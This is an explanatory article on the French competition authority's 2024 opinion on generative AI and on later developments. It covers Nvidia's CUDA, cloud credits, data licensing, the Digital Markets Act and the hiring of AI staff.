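# The French competition authority's June 2024 opinion on generative AI

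## What the opinion is and how it describes the market

On 28 June 2024 the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, adopted *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024), an analysis of competition in generative artificial intelligence, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The Autorité looked mainly at the companies that build these systems and at the specialised chips, rented computing power, data, skilled staff and large sums of money they need. It found that a few large technology companies have easier access to these resources than their smaller rivals, warned that this could close the market to newcomers, and made ten proposals for keeping it open.

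### Legal status and procedure

The Autorité, an independent body created in 2009, punishes anticompetitive conduct, reviews mergers and issues opinions. Its representatives told members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that competition law can be used to check whether powerful digital companies abuse their position, but that competition authorities have no legitimacy to set the aims of economic policy.

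The French Commercial Code lets the Autorité study a sector on its own initiative and publish an opinion, which is an analysis with recommendations that nobody has to follow. Unlike an opinion, an infringement case can end in a fine, an order to change conduct, or binding commitments offered by the company. In an infringement case, investigators send the company a statement of objections, which formally sets out the accusations, and the company can contest it.

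The Autorité wrote in paragraph 5 of the opinion that it did not intend to classify anyone's conduct under Articles 101 and 102 of the EU treaty. Article 101 prohibits agreements and looser coordination between companies that restrict competition, such as a cartel that fixes prices. Article 102 prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, for instance by shutting out a rival, but not from holding one. A dominant position is market power that lets a company act largely independently of its competitors and customers. So when the Autorité lists "risks of abuse", it describes conduct that could be unlawful if an investigation proved it, without accusing anyone of it.

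The Autorité announced the inquiry on 8 February 2024 and completed the work in less than five months. It accepted contributions until 22 March, and about 40 companies and other parties replied, along with 10 associations. The Autorité also conducted interviews, held its formal hearing on 29 May, and heard representatives of Google, Microsoft, the French model developer Mistral AI, the telecoms company Orange, the start-up association France Digitale and the Directorate General for Enterprise, a government department. Much of the evidence in the opinion consists of remarks from an unnamed "stakeholder". Many contributors presumably compete with the companies they describe, or buy from them, but readers usually cannot tell which ones do.

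Other authorities began examining generative AI before France did, so it is hard to credit the French opinion with starting European scrutiny of the sector, whatever it may have added later. The British authority published a first report on foundation models in September 2023 (updated in April 2024), and the Portuguese authority followed with a study in November. The European Commission called for contributions on generative AI on 9 January 2024, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI investments and partnerships on 25 January, two weeks before the French announcement. The Autorité cites all four and spoke to authorities that had done such work.

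### From chips to users

Developers first train a generative model on a vast body of data, most of it from publicly accessible sources. They compare the model's predictions with target values and adjust its parameters, also called weights, to bring the two closer. The result is a foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt to many tasks. One contributor to the consultation estimated that training a state-of-the-art model with around 70 billion parameters takes 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations in parallel) running for a few weeks.

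Fine-tuning adapts the trained model to a narrower use. A developer might continue the training on legal texts, or have people rate the model's answers and adjust it to match their preferences. This takes much less data and computing power than the initial training, and anyone who has the weights can do it. Inference is the use of the finished model, and every request requires new computation. A few GPUs may be enough for a small model with few users, but the cost grows with the size of the model and the number of users.

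Chip designers are at the upstream end of this chain. Nvidia is the leader, AMD and Intel are its traditional rivals, and newer companies such as Cerebras and Groq are entering the market. Cloud providers rent out the computing power. They include the three "hyperscalers" (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud), smaller general providers such as OVHcloud, and AI specialists such as CoreWeave. Researchers who agree to publish their work can instead use public supercomputers such as Jean Zay in Orsay, near Paris.

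The Autorité named OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Hugging Face as the principal model developers outside the large technology groups. Hugging Face also runs the main platform for sharing open models. These developers' models reach the public through chatbots such as ChatGPT or through the products of companies such as Zoom. They reach businesses largely through Model-as-a-Service (MaaS) catalogues, in which a cloud provider offers its own models and those of other developers.

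The Autorité describes Google and Microsoft as the two companies present across the whole chain. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine, office software and Android phone operating system. Microsoft has a cloud, office software, a search engine and its own chip, announced in 2023. However, its place among the leading model developers depended heavily on its partner OpenAI. The Autorité included OpenAI in Microsoft's chain because most of Microsoft's AI services ran on OpenAI's models.

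Amazon also blurs the distinction between these two and the rest. The Autorité put it among the companies active only "at certain specific layers", but also described it as having chips, a cloud, a family of models, a MaaS catalogue and a voice assistant. Another passage groups Amazon with Google and Microsoft as vertically integrated, meaning active at successive stages of production.

### Why the market might concentrate

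The opinion's central argument starts with the cost of inputs. The Autorité found several barriers to entry, which are costs or obstacles that keep new competitors out. It cited estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost over $4 million and GPT-4 over $78 million, and noted that developers must keep spending on new versions to stay competitive. Companies in the sector raised about $22 billion in 2023, up from about $4 billion the year before, and more than 70% of the money went to developers of foundation models.

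Large technology companies overcome these barriers more easily. They buy chips in bulk or design their own, they own services that generate data, and they can pay staff more. A start-up cannot easily copy advantages that come from a search engine or cloud business built over many years.

Economies of scale widen the gap, because training is a fixed cost that a developer pays once per model, however many people use it. The average cost per user is *F/n + c*, where *F* is the cost of training, *n* the number of users and *c* the cost of serving one user. A training cost of $78 million comes to $78 per user with one million users, and 78 cents with 100 million. There are also economies of scope, because a company that has paid for one foundation model can adapt it cheaply to many uses, as Google did when it derived a medical model from Gemini. The Autorité also saw network effects, because user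 feedback helps improve the model and a better model attracts more users. It inferred from all this that the conditions existed for "strong concentration" to the benefit of the large companies.

The step about scale is the weakest. In ordinary software *c* is close to zero, so the company with the most users almost automatically has the lowest cost per user. In generative AI, as the Autorité itself pointed out, *c* is not close to zero, and it doesn't disappear as users are added. Size can lower *c* somewhat, since large data centres save on cooling, labour and security, but the advantage is smaller than in search engines or social networks. A high *c* instead favours a company with enough cash to serve a growing audience at a loss.

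The Autorité also described developments that make it easier to enter the market. Some models use only part of their network for each request. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B, for example, activates 39 billion of its 141 billion parameters. Mistral AI released a model within months of its founding and had only 22 employees at the end of 2023. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, let other companies skip training.

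The Autorité thought these forces real but limited. Published weights help companies fine-tune a model but do little for those that want to train their own. Efficiency gains had not reduced the computing power used for the most advanced models. According to Stanford University figures that the Autorité quoted, Google's Gemini Ultra (2023) took almost seven million times as much computation to train as its original Transformer (2017).

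### Ecosystems instead of markets

The Autorité declined to define a relevant market, the set of products that customers treat as substitutes. Competition cases normally begin with this step because an authority needs it to calculate market shares and assess whether a company is dominant. The Autorité said that it lacked the information to do so because models varied widely and the ways of selling them were still taking shape. Some contributors proposed two markets, one for the design and initial training of foundation models and another for specialised models. Others asked whether an office program with an AI assistant belongs to the same market as one without, which the Autorité left open.

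The French authority suggested that competition authorities should in some cases analyse ecosystems instead. In a 2023 opinion on cloud computing, it had used the term for a set of integrated services, some from the provider and some from outside developers, that customers use together. An analysis confined to one product could miss effects on competition that carry over from one product to another, as when Microsoft adds an AI assistant to Word and Excel.

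The argument holds up as a reason for vigilance even without a defined market. Without knowing any company's market share, an authority can show that training is expensive and that some companies can more easily afford it than others. Some legal tools do not require a defined market either. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed obligations on large platforms designated as "gatekeepers" on the basis of quantitative thresholds or a qualitative assessment. French law on abuse of economic dependence concerns the relationship between two trading partners and applies even where neither is dominant.

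The Autorité ranked the law on abuse of dominance above its other traditional tools. Under the case law it cites, a company can commit an abuse with effects in a second market only if it dominates a first market, the two are sufficiently related, and special circumstances justify intervention. An ecosystem cannot serve as that first market. The Autorité called it premature to draw conclusions about market power, but eight paragraphs later it wrote that Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in components for training.

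The lack of a settled market definition weakens the forecast of concentration most, because concentration is measured by market shares. The Autorité's chronology lists 15 notable models that 12 companies released between February and June 2024. The market does not appear to have been closing then, though this may have been a crowded early phase before a shake-out. The Autorité also limited how long its analysis would apply, writing that a technology beyond today's language models would require a new one.

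### The recommendations

The ten proposals fall into five groups, and most of them need no new legislation.

| Group | Addressee | What the Autorité asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regulation (proposals 1–3) | European Commission; DGCCRF (the French consumer and anti-fraud directorate); EU AI Office and the French authority for the AI Act | Consider designating MaaS providers under the DMA; watch the use of cloud credits in AI; keep the AI Act from holding back smaller companies |
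| Competition law (4) | Competition enforcement authorities | Stay vigilant and use all available tools quickly |
| Computing power (5–7) | European and French public authorities; supercomputer operators | Invest in supercomputers; consider opening them to companies for a fee, with priority for research; set openness criteria for models trained on them |
| Data (8–9) | Public authorities, rights holders and other data owners | Encourage prices that vary with use, and bundled licences; make more data available, especially in French |
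| Investments (10) | European Commission | Request more information on minority investments when gatekeepers report mergers |

The proposal on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, follows from the reasoning about fixed costs. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. A large company can spread the cost of this work over far more revenue than a start-up can. The Autorité therefore asked regulators to ensure that the Act did not hinder small companies and that the largest companies did not misuse it to strengthen their position.

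The opinion gave no estimate of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act. It singled out only one provision, the exemption for open-source models, because "open" can mean very different things. The exemption is narrower than the opinion's main text suggests. The article quoted in a footnote lifts the duties on documentation and information but keeps those on copyright and training content. Models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training computation exceeds a very high threshold, get no exemption, so part of the burden falls on the developers best able to bear it.

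### The later inquiry into chatbots

The 2024 opinion dealt only incidentally with consumer services. The Autorité returned to them on 9 January 2026, when it announced an inquiry into "conversational agents", or chatbots. It said the number of users grew by more than 60% in 2024 and named ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral AI's Le Chat, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot as the key services. It excluded the relationship between chatbots and search engines from the inquiry. Interested parties had until 6 March to reply, according to *The Autorité launches a public consultation on conversational agents* (2026).

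The Autorité adopted another opinion as a result, *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), on 17 July 2026. By then it had widened the subject to AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of tasks with some autonomy. It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than 84% of the sector worldwide in May 2026, a figure that BTW Media (2026) traces to the data company Sensor Tower. *AI agents*, the Autorité's English summary, says that entry is easier here than in model training because a newcomer can use someone else's model. Growth is harder, because an established company can place its agent inside a phone system or office suite that people already use, while a newcomer has to find its own users.

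The sector did concentrate, at least among services for users, but two of the three leaders are AI developers rather than established technology groups. The Autorité acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached their position without controlling the whole chain, although both had large technology groups as partners. The new opinion also revised the 2024 account of costs. The total cost of inference can far exceed that of training, and agents that work in several steps raise it further. Several contributors again complained that regulatory compliance costs favour incumbents, so the worry about the AI Act remains, but these complaints do not show how large the effect is.

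The Autorité made six recommendations, found no infringement and did not rule out future cases. It asked public authorities to apply existing rules fully before adding new ones, and companies to make it easier for users to move their data from one agent to another. It also repeated two requests from 2024, asking for close attention to large companies' investments in AI developers and for the Commission to consider bringing catalogues of AI models under the DMA.

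## Computing power: Nvidia's CUDA and cloud credits

A company that trains a large model usually depends on Nvidia for chips and on a cloud provider for access to them. Switching chips requires reworking software, and switching cloud providers requires moving data and tools and sometimes rebuilding the model. The Autorité saw a competition risk in both, though its evidence was more concrete for the cloud than for chips.

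### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its GPUs. Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They use a library such as PyTorch, which calls routines that Nvidia has tuned for its chips, and CUDA runs those routines on the GPU. For example, one routine multiplies two large tables of numbers, the operation that takes up most of the computing in training. A contributor told the Autorité that deep learning libraries use CUDA "almost systematically".

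AMD offers a similar layer called ROCm, which PyTorch can also call, so a simple program may run on an AMD chip with few changes. Routines that a developer has written to speed up its own model are harder to move, because someone has to translate them, check the results and tune them again for a chip that organises its work differently. For example, Nvidia's GPUs execute threads (small parallel streams of instructions) in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre chips use groups of 64, and code arranged around the smaller group can leave part of the AMD chip idle. Google's TPUs, designed specifically for AI, differ even more from Nvidia's GPUs. They need a different compiler and can't run hand-written CUDA routines.

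The dependence is also self-reinforcing. Developers write for CUDA because most existing code uses it, and each new program adds to that code. A rival chip has to be cheaper or faster by enough to justify switching. One contributor told the Autorité in 2024 that the use of ROCm appeared to be "very marginal". The Autorité listed attempts to make switching easier, including Triton, OpenAI's open-source language for writing fast GPU routines, and the UXL Foundation, through which Google, Intel and others planned software for several kinds of chip.

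### What the Autorité concluded and what it passed on

In paragraph 241, the Autorité gives its own, hedged assessment that Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position". The next paragraph reports concerns raised by others. France Digitale, which had interviewed about 40 companies, named price fixing, restricted supply, unfair contract terms and discrimination as potential risks. Other concerns were the sector's dependence on CUDA and, for general-purpose cloud providers, Nvidia's investments in specialised providers such as CoreWeave. The passage gives no example of Nvidia fixing a price or refusing to supply a customer.

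The complaint that only CUDA is "100% compatible" with the GPUs everyone needs is also weaker than it sounds, because Nvidia wrote CUDA for those GPUs and full compatibility is to be expected. For a competition case, it matters more whether Nvidia does anything to stop customers from moving their existing code to other chips, which the Autorité did not discuss there.

France Digitale was more specific about CoreWeave, saying that Nvidia's preferred partners could offer GPUs at rates "80% more cost-effective" than general-purpose clouds. This could mean 80% more computing for the same money, which makes the price about 44% lower, or a price 80% lower. A medium-sized cloud company would struggle to compete with either. But a specialist may have lower costs, so the figure alone is not enough to show that Nvidia treated its partners favourably.

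The prices in the opinion are now out of date, but they explain why few developers owned their chips. One contributor said the H100, then Nvidia's benchmark GPU, cost €30,000 to €40,000. At that price, the 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model would have cost €30 million to €80 million, excluding electricity, cooling and buildings. Few start-ups could buy that much equipment for one training run, especially when newer chips would soon outperform it.

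Large buyers seem to have gotten better terms. The Autorité cited an estimate that Meta's plan to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024 would cost about €8.3 billion, or roughly €24,000 per chip. That is 20% to 40% below the price quoted to the Autorité. The two estimates come from different sources, so the gap is only rough, but it fits the claim that large companies negotiate preferential deals. Even these companies had trouble getting enough chips during the shortage.

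### The investigation of Nvidia

The French investigation of Nvidia is separate from the opinion and began before it. In September 2023 investigators carried out a dawn raid. The Autorité announced it as an inspection in the graphics card sector and did not name a company, but the investigators had searched Nvidia's French offices as part of a wider inquiry into cloud computing, according to The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026). The search later led to a dedicated case.

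In July 2024, days after the Autorité adopted the opinion, Reuters reported that the regulator was preparing to charge Nvidia, which would have made France the first country to do so. The Autorité confirmed that month that it was investigating the company. The investigation was still open on 9 July 2026, when Umberto Berkani, the general rapporteur, who heads the investigators, told reporters, "We are nearing the end of the investigation" (Rosemain and Brice, *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*, Reuters).

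Berkani gave no date for a ruling and did not say whether charges would follow. If the investigators consider the case solid, they will send Nvidia a statement of objections, which it can answer in writing and at a hearing. A separate panel, the Autorité's college, then decides. The Next Web notes that this stage often takes a year or more, and that a fine could reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover. Nvidia has said that it complies with competition rules and competes on the merits of its technology.

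The Next Web reports that the inquiry centres on dependence on CUDA and the investments in AI cloud companies. The Autorité relayed both concerns in 2024, and no decision has tested either.

The pace fits poorly with the opinion's call for authorities to act "swiftly and effectively". The Autorité noted that it can order interim measures, often in less than six months, when conduct causes serious and immediate harm. A full investigation requires more proof and takes longer, but nearly three years is a long time in a market where Nvidia replaces its best chip every year or two.

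### Nvidia's money in the cloud

CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI, mostly on Nvidia's GPUs. In May 2024 it raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $19 billion. Nvidia is a shareholder, and in September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had also committed to buy, until April 2032, cloud capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion. A guarantee like this reassures lenders, and a cloud company that can borrow more can buy more Nvidia chips.

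LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's financing of specialised clouds that buy its chips could expose it to an antitrust case.

Nvidia's investment in cloud companies such as CoreWeave probably affects competition differently in clouds and in chips. The Autorité worried that the large technology companies would end up controlling computing power, and funding CoreWeave, a new competitor to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, reduces that risk. But AMD has to sell to cloud companies partly funded by Nvidia, its main rival, and a general provider such as OVHcloud may have to compete with clouds that get chips on better terms. Beyond the investment itself, a case would need evidence about those terms, such as a discount that depends on not buying from AMD.

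### How free credits can make a later move expensive

Cloud credits let customers use computing and other services free for a limited time. The three hyperscalers offered them to start-ups of all kinds, but the Autorité found in 2024 that the amounts were especially large for AI start-ups. Google offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 over two years, against $200,000 for others. Amazon offered up to $100,000, and up to $300,000 more to start-ups that used its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia. Microsoft offered up to $150,000.

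A cloud provider can keep a customer without being the cheapest. Suppose an AI start-up uses $20,000 of computing a month, so Google's full offer lasts seventeen and a half months. By then its engineers know Google's tools, and its data and software are on Google's services. Another provider now offers the same computing for $17,000 a month. Moving would save $3,000 a month but cost $60,000 in engineers' time, testing and data transfer. The start-up would need 20 months to recover that, so it would stay with Google if it looked only a year ahead. The figures for use and moving are invented.

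Switching providers can cost far more when a customer has used a hyperscaler's automated tools to build or fine-tune a model. Some hyperscalers never hand over the finished model, so the customer can run it only on their infrastructure and, as the Autorité put it, would have to recreate it from scratch to leave. A start-up that adapts its software to Trainium to get Amazon's bonus becomes less dependent on CUDA but more dependent on Amazon, which offers those chips through its own cloud.

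There is still a good case for credits. They pay for training and testing when a start-up has little money, and the Autorité accepted that start-ups find them attractive. The three hyperscalers also compete by outbidding one another. And it is not clear that the lock-in is profitable. In the example, Google would charge $3,000 a month more than its rival, and at that rate would need almost ten years to recover the $350,000. The offer makes sense if the credits cost Google much less than their face value, or if a few of the start-ups become very large customers. When Amazon extended its credits to other developers' models, it said it wanted start-ups to "continue to choose AWS as their first stop".

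Smaller cloud providers have the stronger complaint about credits, because they cannot give away hundreds of thousands of dollars to every promising company. They may lose a customer at the start even if their service would be better or cheaper in the long run. In its 2023 opinion on the cloud, the Autorité had already doubted that all providers could match such offers. It did not measure how many AI start-ups stayed with a provider because of credits, so the size of the effect is unknown.

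### Rules on credits and switching

The SREN Law of 21 May 2024, enacted a month before the opinion, limits cloud credits to one year and bans exclusivity clauses. The economy minister can fine companies that break these rules. The Autorité therefore asked the DGCCRF to monitor how companies use credits in AI, and did not ask for a new law.

Under the limit, the start-up in the example would use $240,000 of Google's offer in its first year and lose the other $110,000, unless Google let it use the credits faster. It would also have to start comparing prices sooner, which is the purpose of the rule.

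The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers switching between cloud providers but does not limit credits. Customers can end a cloud contract with at most two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. The SREN Law's articles on transfer fees and on making cloud services work together expire on the same day, to keep French law in line with the European rules.

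None of this covers the cost of rewriting software. In the example, free data transfer might take a few thousand dollars off the $60,000, but most of the rest would be engineers' time. The Data Act does more for a company with a lot of data and standard software than for one that has built its model around a particular chip or a provider's own tools.

### Model catalogues and the Digital Markets Act

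The Autorité wanted the European Commission to consider bringing the hyperscalers' model-as-a-service catalogues under the Digital Markets Act because doing so would ban some harmful conduct in advance instead of leaving it to long investigations.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to the services it lists, which do not include model-as-a-service (MaaS). The list does include "cloud computing services", and the Autorité suggested that a MaaS catalogue might fall into that category if it connects businesses with end users. The Commission could then designate a provider, even one below the quantitative thresholds. If MaaS does not fall into that category, legislators would have to amend the DMA to cover it.

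In June 2024 the Commission had not designated any company as a gatekeeper for cloud services. On 18 November 2025 it opened two investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be designated even though neither met the thresholds, and a third into whether the DMA's obligations suit cloud services. It aimed to finish the two company investigations in about a year. These partly address the French proposal, but they concern the cloud as a whole and do not cover Google Cloud. The Autorité repeated its request about model catalogues in July 2026, so it evidently did not consider the matter settled.

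### Public supercomputers

The Autorité suggested letting companies pay to use public supercomputers, with fees that could help buy new chips. Researchers could already use them for free if they published their work. Under this arrangement, a team from CentraleSupélec, a French engineering school, had trained the French-English model CroissantLLM on the Jean Zay supercomputer.

Public supercomputers are small by industry standards. An extension planned for June 2024 gave Jean Zay 1,456 H100 GPUs, about enough to train one 70-billion-parameter model if no one else used them. Meta trained Llama 3 on two clusters of 24,000 GPUs each. Public supercomputers are also of little help once a model is finished, because users get access for only a few weeks or months and a commercial service has to run all the time. One contributor told the Autorité that many French start-ups train on a public machine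 and then use private providers, including Amazon, to serve their customers.

Europe has since opened its supercomputers further, though not quite as the Autorité proposed. EuroHPC, the European partnership that buys supercomputers, had already invited applications from private companies in March 2024. It now runs "AI factories", which combine computing with technical support and give start-ups and small companies free computing time. This helps more young companies than charging a fee would, but the upgrades have to be funded from public budgets.

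### Rival chips, cheaper training and open weights

Contributors to the 2024 consultation expected computing power to become easier to get as more companies sold AI chips. Sales by Nvidia's rivals have grown. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install AMD GPUs drawing six gigawatts of power, and Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs. OpenAI and Anthropic can use chips that do not run CUDA because, unlike a company with 20 staff, they have the engineers to rewrite their software and buy enough chips to make the work worthwhile. Anthropic also gets its TPUs through Google's cloud, so it reduces its dependence on Nvidia partly by depending on Google. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that most estimates still put Nvidia's share of AI accelerator sales well above 70%, and some analysts expected it to rise.

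The cost of training has changed more than the Autorité expected. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run at about $5.6 million in its December 2024 technical report, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour. The run used 2,048 GPUs for roughly eight weeks. That is close to the number of chips in the French estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model, yet DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion at a time. The figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and buying the chips, so a newcomer could not have entered the market for $5.6 million. Still, it suggests that the Autorité gave too little weight to efficiency.

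DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia despite its cheaper training. It trained on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and wrote some of its code in Nvidia's low-level instructions to get more performance from them. This kind of optimization saves money but makes it harder to switch chips later.

DeepSeek published the model's weights, and both DeepSeek and Alibaba have made strong Chinese open-weight models widely available. The Autorité noted in 2024 that published weights help those who use a model more than those who want to train a new one. At the time, Hugging Face held over 700,000 models, but there were only hundreds of foundation models. To reproduce a model, a developer would also need its training code and data. One contributor told the Autorité that knowing the weights is "of only marginal use" for training a new model.

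The distinction still holds, although DeepSeek also described its training methods in detail, and other developers can learn from those even without the data. Open weights are a more direct help to a business that only wants to use AI. It can run the model with any provider that has suitable chips, without relying on a hyperscaler's catalogue, but it still has to pay for the computing.

### Electricity

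The Autorité also warned in 2024 that energy could become a new barrier to entry, through its cost or because large companies invested in its production. Large clusters use a lot of power. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 2,000 of them need 1.4 megawatts and one of Meta's 24,000-GPU clusters needs about 17, before cooling. A small developer can rent space in an existing data centre, but a company that wants to build a cloud business needs a large grid connection. It must compete for one with companies that can sign long-term electricity contracts and wait years to be connected.

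In December 2025 the Autorité published a study of AI's energy use, in which it treated access to electricity as a competition issue in its own right. The G7 digital ministers said in their 2026 declaration that a competition summit would examine computing power, data, energy and talent. The Autorité and the DGCCRF hosted the summit in Paris on 4 December, according to the Autorité's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

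## Access to data, skilled staff and users

A developer that has secured computing power still needs data, people who can train a model on it, and users. The Autorité thought large technology companies had an advantage in all three. It had plenty of evidence on data but relied mostly on precedents from other industries for its view on staff.

### Public data and the data companies keep

In 2024 the public web still offered plenty of training data. Meta trained Llama 3, released that April, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A month later Hugging Face published FineWeb, which gave newcomers free access to about as much text, taken from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. However, contributors told the Autorité that cleaning data can take months and that quality would matter more than volume in future.

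The Autorité worried that this supply would shrink. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, and a French society of visual artists had published a guide to opting out of AI uses. Reddit and Twitter had raised the price of the interfaces that developers use to collect posts. One contributor said that nobody could now copy the whole web as OpenAI had done for GPT-3.

If public data becomes harder to use, companies with their own data gain an advantage. Google has its search index and YouTube, which reportedly holds 10 billion videos. Microsoft has the Bing search index and GitHub, the leading platform for sharing code. Other companies have limited access to this data. YouTube's chief executive said that training OpenAI's video model Sora on YouTube videos would break the site's terms, and Microsoft reportedly threatened to cut off search engines that license Bing's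 index if they used it to train AI. The public dataset YouTube Commons has transcripts of just over two million videos, about 0.02% of YouTube's total.

A company is not always allowed to train on the data its platform stores, because much of it belongs to the people who uploaded it. Most of the large companies told the Autorité that their advantage was limited, since everyone can use public data. The Autorité replied that these companies have both public data and the data on their own platforms, and that developers' licence deals suggest public data is not always enough. The second point is weaker, because a developer may also buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit.

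### How an expensive data deal could hurt rivals

Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year for its data. OpenAI had announced ten deals with content providers by 20 June 2024, and had reportedly offered several media groups $1 million to $5 million a year. Its deal with News Corp was worth about $250 million over five years. That averages about $50 million a year, almost two-thirds of the estimated $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

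Some contributors feared that large companies might overpay on purpose. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general strategy in 1983 as "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a publisher would accept $10 million a year for its archive, but a developer with 100 million users offers $50 million. The developer's cost rises from 10 cents to 50 cents per user. A rival with two million users would now have to pay $25 per user instead of $5, and probably goes without. The large developer has overpaid by $40 million, but it comes out ahead if the weaker competition lets it earn more than 40 cents extra per user. (The figures are invented.)

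This works only if the small developer has to pay the same price. The Autorité pointed out that data is "non-rival", meaning that a seller can supply the same data to more than one customer. In the example, the publisher could earn another $1 million by selling a second copy to the small developer at that price. Reddit sold its data to both Google and OpenAI within three months. However, the Autorité knew of no press publisher that had sold to several developers at different prices.

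An exclusivity clause would prevent the seller from selling the same data to another buyer, so the terms of a deal matter more than its price. The Autorité also relayed a concern about deals in which a large company pays partly in cloud services or free use of its models, since a smaller rival may have neither to offer.

The Autorité wrote that high payments to content creators could themselves be an abuse of a dominant position. Such a case would be awkward to bring, because publishers were complaining that developers paid them nothing, and an authority would have to show that a price made sense only as a way of excluding competitors. The theory also did not fit the facts of 2024 well. As far as the Autorité knew, only OpenAI had made such deals with press publishers, and it was itself a newcomer, though backed by Microsoft.

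### Is data an essential input?

Marty (2024), in *L'Intelligence Artificielle générative et actifs concurrentiels critiques*, questions how far data explains success in digital markets. Historically, the winning companies attracted users with a better service and gained data as a result, rather than winning because they had the most data. Marty also asks whether the leading model developers are new entrants. If they are, imposing special obligations on them could weaken competition with the established groups.

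Marty doesn't dismiss the worry that even an entrant with equally good technology might be unable to match a dominant company that constantly receives fresh, varied and verified data. But a company that wins because it uses data better has not broken competition law, even if its lead becomes permanent.

European courts have traditionally set a high bar for forcing a dominant company to share an input, and usually ask whether rivals could do business without it. In 2024, rivals could probably do without a dominant company's general training text, because they could use datasets such as FineWeb. A search index is a more plausible candidate for forced sharing, because a chatbot needs one to answer questions about current events and few companies have built one that covers the whole web.

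### The fine over press content

The Autorité had dealt with a dispute over AI and content before it finished the opinion. A 2019 French law gives press publishers and agencies a "related right", similar to copyright, over the online use of their work. In June 2022 Google accepted binding commitments on how it would negotiate payment. In Decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024, its fourth in the case in four years, the Autorité fined Google €250 million for breaking some of these commitments, according to the Autorité's *Related rights*.

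*French competition watchdog hits Google with 250 million euro fine* (The Star, 2024) reported that Google had broken four of its seven commitments. Part of the case concerned its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini. Google had trained Bard on press content without telling the publishers or the Autorité. It had also linked the use of that content in Bard to its display in services such as Google Search, so publishers had no effective way to opt out of Bard and still appear in those services.

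Google settled without contesting the allegations. The Autorité fined it for breaking commitments, including some unrelated to AI, and left open whether the related right covers use in an AI service. The decision therefore helped publishers that wanted notice and a real way to opt out, but did not give them a right to be paid when their content is used for training.

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened its own investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI answers in its search engine without appropriate payment, and whether publishers could refuse without losing their place in search results. The investigation also covers YouTube, whose terms let Google train on uploaded videos but bar rival developers from doing so.

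### Different prices for different uses

To protect publishers' income without pricing out small developers, the Autorité proposed that the price of data reflect its use. In initial training, a newspaper archive is a small part of a huge dataset that must also include encyclopaedias and scientific articles. In fine-tuning, specialised data such as medical records is worth more. Publishers can charge most when a chatbot looks up information to answer questions about the day's news, because it needs that day's newspapers to do so.

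The second part of the proposal was bundled licences. If a developer had to negotiate with 1,000 publishers and spent €5,000 on each contract, it would spend €5 million before it got any data, a much greater burden for a start-up than for Google. A single licence covering all the publishers would remove most of this cost. But publishers that sell together no longer compete on price, so a bundle could also raise the price of the data unless someone supervises the terms.

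The Autorité addressed the proposal partly to the Higher Council for Literary and Artistic Property, which was studying payment for AI uses for the culture ministry. French copyright policy has since focused on an earlier problem, that rights holders usually cannot prove a developer used their work. In December 2025 a group of senators introduced a bill under which courts would presume such use when evidence makes it plausible, unless the developer proves otherwise. The bill would strengthen rights holders in negotiations but would not make prices vary by use. It could also be harder on small developers, which would need good records of their training data to defend themselves.

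### No-poach agreements and the hiring of whole teams

A model developer can be very small, so losing a few people can do a lot of damage. The Autorité discussed no-poach agreements, in which companies promise not to hire each other's employees. These agreements hold down pay and make it harder for people to change jobs. The Autorité also discussed large companies hiring a start-up's whole team. The employees often earn more, but the start-up may no longer be able to compete.

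The law on no-poach agreements is fairly clear. In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over such agreements, and the case was settled. The European Commission considers these agreements likely to restrict competition "by object", so an authority does not have to prove their effects. In November 2023 the Autorité's investigators accused several engineering and IT companies of anticompetitive agreements in job markets, and in June 2025 the Autorité imposed fines totalling €29.5 million in that case. Neither case involved developers of AI models.

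Team hiring is harder to judge. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the 70 employees of Inflection, a US start-up that had developed its own models. Some authorities considered whether this amounted to a merger. The Autorité suggested another approach, treating such hiring as an attempt to exclude a competitor and therefore as a possible abuse of a dominant position. An authority would first have to show that the company was dominant, then determine whether it wanted the engineers or mainly wanted to deprive its rival of them. This would be difficult because the same job offer could serve both purposes. An overly strict rule would also hurt employees by limiting their freedom to change jobs.

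Under French civil law, a company can also sue for unfair competition if a rival recruits its staff by unfair means and disorganises its business. It can win compensation, but probably too late to save a start-up.

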